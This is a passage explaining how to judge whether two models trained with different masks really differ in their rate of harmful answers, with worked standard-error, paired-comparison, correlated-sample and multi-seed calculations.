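Suppose the model trained with mask A gives a harmful answer to 6% of 800 requests, and the model trained with mask B to 8% of another 800. The standard error of the difference between two rates p₁ and p₂, measured on n₁ and n₂ independent samples, is

SE = √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ]

The standard error of the difference is √(0.06 × 0.94/800 + 0.08 × 0.92/800) ≈ 0.0127, or about 1.3 percentage points. The observed difference of 2 points is about 1.6 standard errors. Two equally safe models would differ by at least that much about 12% of the time, and the 95% confidence interval runs from mask A being 4.5 points better to 0.5 points worse. This evidence is too weak to decide between the masks. The developer would need about 2,550 samples per model for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 6% and 8% at the usual 5% significance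 level.

Testing both models on the same 800 requests can make a difference between them much easier to detect. Suppose model A fails on 48 requests and model B on 64, with 40 requests in common. Then only A fails on 8 requests, and only B fails on 24. The standard error of the difference in counts is about √(8 + 24) ≈ 5.7, so the gap of 16 is 2.8 standard errors. The failure rates are still 6% and 8%, but the evidence that these two models differ is now fairly strong.

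Repeated answers to the same question have the opposite effect. If a developer collects m answers to each question and those answers have a correlation of ρ, then n answers are worth about

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With 100 answers to each of eight questions and a correlation of only 0.1, 800 answers are worth about 73. Comparing the models question by question recovers some of the lost precision, but eight questions still say little about other requests. Verma gives an example of how misleading a small test can be: a ranking based on 36 samples changed when the test grew to 500.

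None of these calculations covers the variation between training runs. O'Brien and colleagues' repeated midtraining suggests that this variation could easily produce a 2-point difference between two single runs, no matter how many requests the developer tests.

A developer can compare two masks by training a model with each one on several seeds and comparing the results seed by seed. Suppose mask A does better by 1, 4 and 1 points on three seeds. Its average advantage is 2 points, with a standard error of 1 point. With only three pairs of runs, the 95% confidence interval extends 4.3 standard errors either way, from −2.3 to 6.3 points. This interval includes zero, so the developer needs more seeds before choosing mask A on safety grounds.
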